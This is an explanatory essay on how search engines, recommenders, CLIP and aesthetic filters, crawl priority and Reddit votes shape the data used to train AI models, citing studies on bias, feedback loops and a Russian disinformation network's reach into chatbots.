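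### When a recommender trains on its own clicks

Many recommenders retrain regularly on reactions to their own recommendations, which can turn a small accident into a lasting difference. Suppose listeners like two songs equally, but one happens to get 52 clicks and the other 48. The recommender puts the first song on top, where everyone sees it, and only half of the listeners look at the second. If half of those who look at a song click on it, the next 1,000 listeners give the first song 500 clicks and the second 250. A recommender that retrains on these clicks without correcting for position will rate the first song twice as highly.

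Chaney and colleagues simulated this loop with 100 users and ten new items at each step. Each user chose an item based on their own preferences and the item's rank. An item at rank 10 carried about 16% as much weight in that choice as an equally attractive item at rank 1. In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it started after ten steps and retrained at each of the next 90.

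They measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped, and compared it with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences. After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon disappeared. With repeated training, every recommender except a random one made users more alike than their preferences justified, with no corresponding gain in how much they liked what they chose. Users who benefited less from the recommendations generally made choices closer to those of their nearest match.

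*T-RECS* (2021) repeated the experiment with new code and 400 runs per recommender. The results were not identical, but, as before, retraining made users much more alike. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated the loop using MovieLens ratings and found that it increased the advantage of popular films and generally affected users in the minority group more strongly.

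*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started its simulations from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, and varied how often users followed recommendations. At the end of the simulation, users who followed them more often could have more varied choices. But with that rate held fixed, each user's choices became less varied over time under every recommender tested. Total demand often became more concentrated on popular items, depending on the recommender and the market.

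It is harder to say how much of this narrowing the recommenders caused. How often the simulated users followed recommendations mainly affected the level of variety, and had little effect on how it changed over time. When they chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were either popular overall or familiar to them, which may explain part of the decline. These studies show that a loop can narrow behavior under plausible assumptions, but they don't measure how much this has happened on any real platform.

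### Google Flu Trends

Changes to a search service can also distort data that people use for an unrelated purpose. Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, used the number of flu-related searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, a measure reported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure.

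Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that Google Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. They suspected that changes to Google's search service were partly responsible. In June 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could lead people without flu to make flu-related searches, which the model would count as signs of illness.

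The evidence is circumstantial, because nobody could rerun those years with the old search service. News coverage of flu may have increased searches too, and Google had chosen its search terms from 50 million candidates to fit only 1,152 data points, which made chance matches likely. But the case fits the "undeclared consumer" problem that Google engineers described, since a useful change to one system may have damaged another. People noticed the problem because the CDC published an independent figure for the same quantity, and most datasets built from search results have no such figure to check against.

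### Replacing clicks with language-model annotations

Some search companies now use language models to grade how well each result answers a query. These grades don't depend on where users looked, and they can cover rare queries that get few clicks. But changing the labeler also changes what the ranker learns to favor, as an earlier comparison between clicks and human judgments showed.

*Algorithmic Vibe in Information Retrieval* (Montazeralghaem, Craswell and colleagues, 2023) compared two web search rankers with the same architecture, one trained on clicks and the other on judges' labels. The words in their results suggested that the click-trained ranker favored blogs, forums, entertainment and sites that require a login, such as the study site Quizlet, while the judge-trained ranker favored dictionary-style pages. The researchers thought judges marked login pages as irrelevant even when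 users found them useful, and gave too much credit to any page with a definition.

Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off between clicks and annotations by Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model. On queries from the Chinese search engine Baidu, they compared the best click-based method with the best annotation method, again using nDCG@10. Clicks were slightly better for common queries, at 0.627 against 0.620. Annotations were better for queries of medium frequency, at 0.654 against 0.638, and for rare ones, at 0.621 against 0.571. According to the researchers, this is because common queries have many relevant results, and clicks help to pick out the most authoritative or useful ones. The language model was better at judging whether a page's text matched the query. Training on both sources worked better than training on either alone.

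The search engine still influenced these annotations. The language model graded only results from the engine's logs, at most ten per query, and received them in the engine's original order. Yu and colleagues kept that order because they expected a well-ordered list to produce better annotations.

*Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes how Walmart used a series of fine-tuned models to grade products for its sponsored search. The models' grades matched those of trained human annotators 89.1% of the time. On 30,303 test queries with human labels, the system trained on these grades scored 0.923 on nDCG@10, compared with 0.878 for the older click-trained system. The improvement was largest for rare queries, and the share of results that annotators rated "embarrassing" fell from 8.7% to 3.5%. In a two-week live test, users clicked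 on ads 1.4% more often.

The new labels don't explain all of this improvement, because the new system also trained in three stages, from easy examples to hard ones. When it trained on all the examples mixed in a single stage, it scored 0.843, below the click-trained system.

The source of the products also mattered. Walmart collected candidates from three existing search systems, which had only about 13–15% of their results in common. When the researchers used only candidates from the click-trained system, the score fell to 0.875, almost the same as that system's own score. This suggests that better labels help little if annotators see only what the old ranker retrieved. Even with all three systems, a relevant product that none of them retrieved could never become a positive example.

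## What have image datasets inherited from search engines and scoring models?

ImageNet, the hand-checked collection that Chen and Gupta used as their benchmark, also began with search results. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and sent the words for each category to several image search engines. The engines returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the builders added more queries, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). For the dog breed "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated their queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

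Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks, then saw the candidate pictures alongside a definition of the category and marked those that contained the object. A picture entered the dataset only if enough workers agreed. The required number varied by category, because people agree more easily on whether a picture shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat. A separate group checked 80 categories of mammals and vehicles and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labeled.

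The workers could remove a wrong picture but couldn't add a missing one, so their checks raised precision but not recall. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query had already fixed the label a picture would get, and the workers only confirmed or rejected it. To keep the collection varied, they were instructed to accept objects that were partly hidden or in cluttered scenes. Using several search engines and languages probably increased variety more than this instruction did, much as Walmart gained from combining three search systems.

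Google did not have people check the labels in JFT-300M, an internal dataset built from the data behind its image search. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used the dataset to study very large training sets. An algorithm combined signals from web pages, the links between them and user feedback to propose over a billion image-label pairs, then cut these to 375 million labels for 300 million images. About 20% of the remaining labels were wrong, and some of the mistakes followed a pattern, such as "tortoise" on pictures of tortoise-shell glasses.

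Sun and colleagues had no way to estimate how many correct labels were missing from JFT, but there are signs that the number was large. JFT pictures had 1.26 labels on average, while pictures in a densely labeled test set had about 37. The two sets contain different pictures, so the difference between these averages doesn't measure how many labels were missing. Training treated every missing label as a negative. A kitchen photograph labeled only "table" would count as evidence against "chair", even if it showed one. The researchers filled in some gaps with a hierarchy of labels, so that every "apple" also counted as "fruit".

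The dataset was still useful. A network trained first on JFT-300M and then on ImageNet reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone.

*Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a training set of 1.45 million pictures collected by matching category names to the tags Flickr users had given their own photographs. The researchers ruled out Google's image search because they wanted to keep other models' judgments out of their data, and because its results change over time.

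### Gender and age in image search

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) is the largest audit of gender in image search. It covered all 3,495 social categories in WordNet, such as "nurse", "banker" and "neighbor", while earlier audits of Google Images had typically covered 50 occupations or fewer. In August 2020 the researchers downloaded the top 100 Google images for each category, using new accounts so that personal search histories wouldn't affect the results. Three people classified the gender of each face, and the researchers then scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men).

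Across the 685 occupations that could be matched to US census figures, the average share of men was about 54% in the census (a score of 0.08) and about 57.5% in Google's images (0.15). The images therefore exaggerated the male majority by 3.5 percentage points on average. They were also more skewed than text. Of 2,986 categories, 62% leaned male in Google's images and 56% in a large collection of news articles, and the associations in images were more extreme for both male and female categories.

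This study compares occupations with their search results but has no figure for all the photographs on the web, so it doesn't show how much the ranking added. The researchers found similar patterns in pictures from Wikipedia, which suggests that Google's ranking isn't the only cause. They think bloggers' choice of pictures and audiences' preferences also contribute.

A later study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), found that women looked younger than men in Google's image results for occupations and social roles, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. In production and service jobs, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but men looked older in Google's images. To check that the people judging the faces weren't responsible, the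 researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. The women were 5.35 years younger than the men in a celebrity dataset built from Google Images, 6.5 years younger on the film site IMDb and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia.

Neither study trained a model on the search results. The 2024 paper's experiment tested people, and those who searched Google Images for pictures of occupations then associated the occupations more strongly with one gender than those who searched for text. The 2025 paper finds that nine language models also associate women with youth, but those models learned from text, so the image rankings can't be the direct cause. In theory, a model trained on these pictures would learn their skew, and the 2024 paper suggests that biases in image generators "may stem in part" from such pictures, but this remains an inference.

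### How CLIP scores a picture and its caption

Since about 2021, dataset builders have often replaced the search engine with a model that scores pictures directly. The usual choice is OpenAI's CLIP.

CLIP has two parts. One turns a picture into a list of hundreds of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. During training, OpenAI adjusted both parts so that a picture and its own caption got similar lists, and mismatched pictures and captions got different ones. To score a new pair, a builder computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, u and v:

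similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the lists' matching numbers. Dividing by the lists' lengths means that only their directions matter. If the picture's list were (1, 0) and the caption's (7, 24), the top would be 7, the lengths would be 1 and 25, and the similarity would be 0.28. The builder then keeps only the pairs that score above a cut-off.

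A high score means that the caption resembles the text that accompanied similar pictures in CLIP's training data. Such captions are often accurate, but an accurate caption can still score low, for example because it is in a language that was rare in that data.

### LAION-5B

The German non-profit LAION used this method to build LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022, *LAION-5B*). LAION started from web pages archived by Common Crawl, a US non-profit, and extracted each picture that had alt text, a short description in the page's code that screen readers can read aloud to blind users. After removing very small pictures and very short texts, LAION scored the remaining pairs with CLIP. It dropped English pairs scoring below 0.28 and pairs in other languages scoring below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pairs.

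Search engines influenced this dataset even though LAION didn't query one. Because these engines use alt text to work out what a picture shows, website owners have a reason to write it for them. Buschek and Thorp found in *Models All The Way Down* that about 140 million pairs came from the shopping platform Shopify, where they say sellers often write alt text to rank well on Google. About 155 million more came from Pinterest, and 72 million from SlidePlayer, which seems to fill in alt text automatically from the words on presentation slides. Buschek and Thorp conclude that the dataset reflects search engines' view of the world more than people's. They support this with examples and don't estimate how much of the text was written for search engines, but Schuhmann and colleagues also list search-engine spam among the known problems with alt text.

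By Buschek and Thorp's count, raising the cut-off by 0.01, from 0.28 to 0.29 for English and from 0.26 to 0.27 for other languages, would have removed 937,489,831 pairs, or 16% of the dataset. Only 22,645 pairs scored above 0.5, and the highest scores mostly went to pictures that contained the same words as their alt text. A picture of the words "SUMMER SALE" captioned "summer sale" can therefore outscore an ordinary photograph with a good description.

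According to Buschek and Thorp, LAION chose the cut-offs by training a model on a sample of the data and testing it on benchmarks such as ImageNet. So the search results used to build ImageNet may have had some influence on LAION-5B too.

Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that filtering with CLIP passes its flaws and biases on to the dataset. They used one of the smaller versions of CLIP because OpenAI hadn't released the larger ones when they started, though they expected a larger version to make fewer mistakes. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford found links to child sexual abuse images, and released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B in 2024. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the cleaning removed 2,236 links and left about 5.5 billion pairs. The cleaning targeted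 illegal material, so it did little about the biases of the CLIP filter.

### Who the CLIP filter removes

Researchers need the rejected pairs to find out what a CLIP filter drops. DataComp, a research competition in filtering image data, published its unfiltered collection, which includes those pairs. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) applied the standard filter, which keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, to a version with 12.8 million pairs. They then compared the pass rates of different groups to estimate each group's inclusion probability.

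English captions passed the filter 48% of the time, while no other common language had a pass rate above about 35%. English made up 35.5% of the unfiltered sample, and because only 30% of all pairs passed, its share rose to about 57% of the filtered data (0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30). Spanish, Dutch, French and German captions passed more often than those in most non-Western languages, perhaps because these four languages resemble English.

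Hong and colleagues also describe a geographic bias toward the West. Most of the website addresses with the lowest pass rates were from non-Western countries. But language seems to explain much of this bias. Among the countries that hosted enough of the websites to compare, India had the highest pass rate (43%) and Japan the lowest (10%). When the researchers looked only at English text, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank, though it didn't always disappear.

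To compare how the filter treated men and women, Hong and colleagues ran 100,000 pictures through Amazon's face-analysis software and kept the roughly 11,000 that showed exactly one face. The software classified 142 faces as male for every 100 it classified as female. After filtering, the ratio was 164 to 100. They call this exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already underrepresented. The gap varied with age. Among faces that appeared to be 40 to 49, 20% of the women's pictures passed the filter, compared with 28% of the men's. Among children and teenagers, girls' pictures passed slightly more often than boys'.

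The pattern for race was different. The researchers used a second method, which grouped faces by their similarity to a reference set. Pictures grouped as Asian passed the filter least often, followed by those grouped as White, Latino and Black. White faces still made up two-thirds of the unfiltered pictures and a majority of the filtered ones.

The researchers also searched the captions for words describing identity. Pass rates ranged from about 30% to about 70%, with "gay", "lesbian", "transgender", "homosexual", "Latinx" and "Christian" among the lowest. The lowest rates were close to the average for the whole collection, but these are English words, and the rates were below the English average of 48%. Captions that mentioned women had a pass rate of 61%. This doesn't contradict the result for faces, because many pictures of women have captions that don't mention gender.

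The type of website mattered more than most of these differences. About 65% of pairs from stock-photo sites passed, compared with 15% from social networks. Stock-photo companies sell pictures through search, so they have good reason to describe them literally, while a caption on a social network might be a joke or a name.

The audit's main limit is that one group's pictures will pass more often even through an unbiased filter if they appear more often on sites with careful alt text. Hong and colleagues say their results are correlations and that changing only the person in a picture might not change its score. The face software also makes more mistakes for some groups than for others.

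### A score for beauty

LAION then ranked its English pairs again by the pictures' predicted attractiveness. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small model that uses a picture's CLIP embedding to predict how much people would say they like it, from 1 to 10. In *LAION-AESTHETICS* (2022), LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, describes subsets with different cut-offs. About 1.2 billion pictures scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6 and 625,000 at least 6.5.

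*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited the predictor, focusing on the 6.5 cut-off, which researchers often use to select pictures for fine-tuning image generators.

They first compared captions of pictures scoring at least 6.5 with captions of all pictures scoring at least 4.5. Of the identity words they searched for, "woman" and "women" were the most overrepresented in the top group, appearing in 15,706 captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ people were underrepresented. "Gay" appeared in 102 captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. Captions mentioning Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more likely to reach the top group, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims were less likely.

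Captions are an imperfect guide to pictures. Taylor and colleagues note that the figures for "Caucasian" and "European" may be low because people tend not to mention race when the subject is white. The word "white" appeared in 9,617 top-scoring captions, but Hong and colleagues found that in their data it mostly described clothes.

The second test used no captions. Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 public-domain pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. The table shows 11 of the museum's 19 departments.

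| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| Arms and Armor | 7,260 | 4.82 | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
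| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favors Western and Japanese art and reproduces an "imperial gaze". The zeros for African, Egyptian and Islamic art are striking, but the table also supports a simpler explanation, which the researchers mention as a partial cause. The predictor gives photographs of objects low scores wherever the objects come from, and many departments mostly hold objects rather than flat pictures such as paintings, prints and photographs of people. European sculpture and decorative arts had almost the same median as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of all. The success of Asian art was also concentrated, with two Japanese printmakers known for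 landscapes, Hokusai and Hiroshige, making 55 of the 177 top pictures.

The museum test is strong evidence of a bias toward flat pictures and weaker evidence of a bias toward particular cultures. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare paintings from different cultures. But whatever the reason for the low scores, a dataset builder who uses the 6.5 cut-off will drop nearly all pictures of African masks or Egyptian statues.

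The third test shows that the predictor strongly favors realism among paintings, so flatness isn't the whole explanation. Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 pictures from WikiArt, an online collection of mostly Western, mostly modern art. Portraits, landscapes and cityscapes made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the pictures that reached the 6.5 cut-off. Of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic Paris streets, 208 reached it. Only one of Picasso's 762 pictures did, along with none of Dalí's 479 and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings.

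### Whose taste the score records

Taylor and colleagues also traced where the ratings came from, using public posts, code and an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains how the predictor was made. About 60% of the 428,632 rated pictures were photographs collected by 2012 from dpchallenge.com, an English-language photography contest. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 volunteers from AI-art communities, and the 50 most active gave 87% of those ratings. The remaining 6% were logos rated by 18 volunteers. Schuhmann's announcement gives somewhat different totals for the three sources.

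The contest photographs had about 210 ratings each, but most of the AI-generated pictures and logos had only one. Buschek and Thorp looked up the contest site's 50 most active reviewers, who together had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

Ratings also varied in meaning, because contest voters judged how well a photograph fitted a theme, such as "skyscapes". Themes like fear tended to get lower scores, so a gloomy photograph could be rated below an equally skilful cheerful one. The predictor learned only the average rating of each photograph, without its theme or how much the voters had disagreed.

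Schuhmann tried several models and picked a simple linear one because its ranking of LAION's pictures looked best to him, although some of the others predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. The ranking therefore partly reflects his own taste, as he openly said.

Photographers' ratings may have led to a preference for realistic pictures, but nobody has tested this by training the same predictor on ratings from a different group. In *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE*, Thoukydidis and hlky (2023) report that hlky, a developer, later retrained the predictor with a newer version of CLIP but used the same rating datasets. They also announced plans to collect new ratings from a wider community.

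### From the datasets to image generators

The audits by Hong and Taylor and their colleagues measured datasets and scoring models. Experiments with trained models have mostly measured accuracy, and by that measure CLIP filtering works well. Schuhmann and colleagues trained new CLIP models on 400 million LAION pairs and compared them with OpenAI's originals. The smallest new model scored 62.9% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's, and the largest scored 72.8%, compared with 75.6%. DataComp's organizers trained models on data filtered in many ways, and their best results came from methods that included CLIP filtering. But Hong and colleagues cite experiments showing that a more accurate CLIP model doesn't always make a better filter.

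These experiments show that the choice of filter changes what a model can do, but not how it changes whom an image generator draws. Other studies have found that Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator trained on LAION data, underrepresents marginalized groups. That could come from the web, the CLIP filter, the aesthetic filter or the training method. To separate these causes, researchers could train one generator on filtered pairs and another on the same number of pairs drawn at random from the same pool. They could then compare what each produces for prompts like "a nurse", which none of the studies described here did.

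Schuhmann writes that the team behind Stable Diffusion trained its first version on pictures with an aesthetic score of 5 or higher. That subset holds about a quarter of LAION's English pairs, while the 6.5 subset holds about 0.03%. Since a stricter cut-off usually makes a dataset more lopsided, the audit at 6.5 probably overstates the skew in the first version's training data. It applies more directly to models later fine-tuned on the smaller subset.

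Much less is known about current image generators. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said that early versions used LAION's datasets. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, it said only that the training data included synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data", without naming the filter. Taylor and colleagues found that other developers have also become cautious about disclosing their data, possibly because of lawsuits and public criticism.

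They did find that at least one company had used the aesthetic predictor to select pictures for an internal dataset. Researchers also use it to grade generated pictures, for example by counting how many score above 6.5. If developers use this score to choose between versions of a generator, the raters' taste can influence the final model even when its training data contain nothing from LAION.

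## Which web pages become training text, and who ranked them first?

LAION found its pictures through Common Crawl's archive of web pages, and developers of language models get much of their text from the same archive. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl. Filtered Common Crawl data supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-3.

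Suppose a village beekeeping club publishes a guide to treating mites. The guide has to pass four gates before a quality classifier scores it:

- **Discovery:** The crawler has to find the guide's address, through a link on another page or a sitemap, which is a file listing a site's pages.
- **Priority:** The address has to score high enough for a place in the next monthly crawl.
- **Download:** Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners state what crawlers may visit. Its crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saves an empty shell if a script loads the text.
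- **Cleaning rules:** Dataset builders often remove duplicates, pages in unwanted languages and pages with words from a blocklist.

Only the priority score is a ranking in the strict sense, and it depends on the links that other website owners have made.

### Harmonic centrality

The main part of this score is harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from all the others. For a site v:

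H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v), summed over every other site u

Here d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from u to v. A site with no route to v adds zero.

Suppose the web has only four sites. The beekeeping club and a garden shop both link to a newspaper, and a hobby blog links to the club. The club and the shop are each one link from the newspaper, and the blog is two links away, so the newspaper scores 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5. The club scores 1. The shop and the blog score 0 because no site links to them.

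*How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), a post on Common Crawl's own blog, reverses the direction and describes the measure as how easily a site can reach others. In the example, that would put the blog first with 1.5 and the newspaper last with 0. Baack, who interviewed Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, describes a score based on incoming links. This makes more sense for a crawler, because any site could raise a score based on outgoing links by linking to popular sites.

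Burns says the crawler is also guided by PageRank, the measure associated with Google's search engine. In its simplest form:

PR(v) = Σ PR(u)/L(u), summed over the sites u that link to v

L(u) is the number of links on u, so a link counts for more if it comes from an important site with few other links. According to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, spammers can inflate PageRank with large groups of interlinked pages, and harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate.

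The size of the web helps explain this. Burns reports that each monthly map of links covers 94 to 163 million domains. If 100 million domains can each reach the newspaper in exactly four links, the newspaper scores 25 million, and 1,000 fake sites linking to it would add at most 1,000. But if the newspaper links to the beekeeping club once, those 100 million domains can reach the club in five links, which gives the club about 20 million. A single link from the well-connected part of the web can therefore matter more than thousands of links from isolated sites, and more than anything in the guide.

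### Who gets crawled

Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. According to Baack, it combines each address's centrality score with an adjustment that favors pages it hasn't fetched recently. It then sets the cut-off so that each crawl contains three to five billion pages. Higher-scoring domains also get more pages. The organization's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would have lower quality because it would reach lower-ranked pages, so Common Crawl treats link rank as a rough sign of quality.

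Search engines once had a more direct influence. From 2013 to 2016, Common Crawl found new pages mainly through lists of addresses that other organizations donated. The search engine startup blekko was one of the most important donors.

Link-based priority makes the crawler less likely to include communities that few other sites link to. Facebook blocks the crawler, so it may never discover a page that people share only there. The crawler also runs from the United States, so a site with several language versions may send it the English one. Baack doesn't estimate how many pages are missing for these reasons. No one knows how likely an ordinary web page is to be included, since even Common Crawl's staff don't know how large the web is.

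Common Crawl says that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its crawls relative to their scores, because its crawler respects robots.txt and tries not to overload servers.

### Ranking pages by their value for training

*CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) replaces link-based priority with an estimate of how useful a page would be for training a language model. Its crawler starts from 10,000 random addresses, downloads the pages and follows their links. A quality classifier from DCLM, a project on selecting training text, scores each newly found page. The crawler collects the 10,000 highest-scoring pages in its queue, follows their links, and repeats until it has 20 million pages.

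They simulated this on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index and compared it with a random crawler and one that prioritized pages with many incoming links. They then trained a separate small language model on 20 million pages from each crawl and tested each model on 23 tasks. On the scale below, 0 is random guessing.

| How the 20 million pages were chosen | Average score | Reading comprehension |
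|---|---|---|
| Link-based crawl | 0.156 | 0.033 |
| Random crawl | 0.175 | 0.024 |
| Link-based crawl of 40 million, best half kept | 0.187 | 0.097 |
| Random crawl of 40 million, best half kept | 0.196 | 0.126 |
| Craw4LLM | 0.213 | 0.083 |
| Sample from the best tenth of all 900 million | 0.224 | 0.148 |

Link-based crawling did worse than choosing pages at random. Craw4LLM reached 95% of the score obtained by filtering the whole collection, but it did worse on reading comprehension than the two crawlers that collected twice as many pages.

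The researchers estimate that the link-based crawler would need to collect 96 million pages to match Craw4LLM, which collected 21% as many. But Craw4LLM has to download a page before it can score it, and the figure rises to 48% when the pages it downloaded but didn't collect are included. The simulation also left out practical limits such as the need to avoid overloading websites.

Craw4LLM replaces one upstream ranker with another, the DCLM classifier, which now determines where the crawler goes. When a builder filters an ordinary crawl, the rejected pages stay in the archive, where others can check them or apply a different filter. But Craw4LLM doesn't follow links from pages it leaves in the queue, so it may never discover the pages those links lead to. The 900 million pages came from a search engine that had already made its own selection.

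### Three votes on Reddit

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, on WebText, a corpus of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). The votes stood in for a label like "worth reading", though people may have voted for a page because it was funny or they agreed with it.

Reddit's ranking affected these votes, just as a search engine's order affects clicks. But three is a low cut-off, and the rule probably excluded far more pages because nobody posted them than because voters disliked them. The beekeepers' guide could get in with a few votes on a beekeeping forum, but however good it was, it had no chance if nobody shared it.

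EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, copied the rule for OpenWebText2, part of a public training dataset called the Pile. Baack says OpenWebText2 contains text from pages posted on Reddit up to April 2020 with at least three upvotes. EleutherAI also used OpenWebText2 as the reference set for filtering Common Crawl, so Reddit's votes influenced which pages were selected even among those nobody had posted there. Baack objects that Reddit's users are mostly male and white, and that some of the links probably came from toxic communities.

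### Learning to answer through a search engine

A search engine can also influence a model without choosing its training text in advance. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser connected to Microsoft's Bing. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. The team also trained a reward model on most of the roughly 21,500 comparisons people made between pairs of the model's answers. In the best version, the model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. People preferred the chosen answer to the demonstrator's 56% of the time.

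The demonstrators and the model both searched with Bing, and the people comparing answers relied on the passages the model quoted. If Bing ranked a useful page so low that no one opened it, that page could hardly contribute to a preferred answer.

Many newer search agents are trained by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. In a common set-up, the model searches, reads the results and answers. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A sensible query therefore gets no reward if the engine returns useless pages and the model can't answer from memory.

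Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained the same language model with four search engines, all using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One returned random passages, and another used BM25, which matches words. The other two used E5, a model that matches meaning. One of these ran an exact search, and the other ran an approximate search, which is faster but misses some good matches.

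| Engine in training and testing | Correct answers | Search habit the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 24.1% | Avoided searching |
| BM25 | 35.2% | Searched more and more often |
| E5, approximate | 37.9% | Searched a moderate amount |
| E5, exact | 43.0% | Searched a moderate amount |

The reward rule was the same in every case, so the engine alone determined whether searching led to a reward. Some of the difference in accuracy comes from having a better engine during the test. When the researchers switched the trained models to Google, the BM25-trained model's accuracy on 125 hard questions rose from 28% to 50%, and the model trained with exact E5 reached 56%. That gap is only eight questions, and it reversed on science questions. The training engine clearly changed the model's behavior, but the engine used at test time mattered more for accuracy.

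The number of retrieved passages also affects training. *Search-R1* (2025) compared training with the top one, three or five passages. With five, the model learned fastest at first, but its reward later fell and became unstable. Three gave the highest reward after 500 steps. The researchers suspect that one passage often missed the answer, while five included more irrelevant text, which may have led the model to use the retrieved text less.

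When pages are missing, training can reward guessing. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked 9,000 training questions against the same widely used copy of Wikipedia and found that it lacked the supporting documents for 3,321 of them. A model still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably often from memory. Their training method compares several attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing when all succeed or all fail. That left 866 questions, almost 10% of the training set, where the model may have been learning from lucky guesses.

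Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, more than switching between the four tested training methods did. When the unanswerable questions were removed instead, the two versions of Wikipedia gave nearly equal results. These experiments all used a fixed collection for training, so they don't show how changes to a commercial engine's ranking would affect a model that trains on live search.

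### The Pravda network

Some publishers try to influence what crawlers and chatbots find. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network's articles were probably flooding training data.

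The following month, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They attributed this to deliberate manipulation by the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

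Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed. They criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all of the 34 answers citing Pravda came from narrow questions that closely matched its stories. They concluded that the cause was a "data void", a topic with few reliable pages for the chatbot to find.

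They also argued that a network trying to exploit data voids would focus on obscure topics, while Pravda translates almost everything. But automatic translation is cheap, and mass publishing will fill some voids whether or not anyone targets them, so this argument isn't decisive. The test also used only 13 English prompts on a single day.

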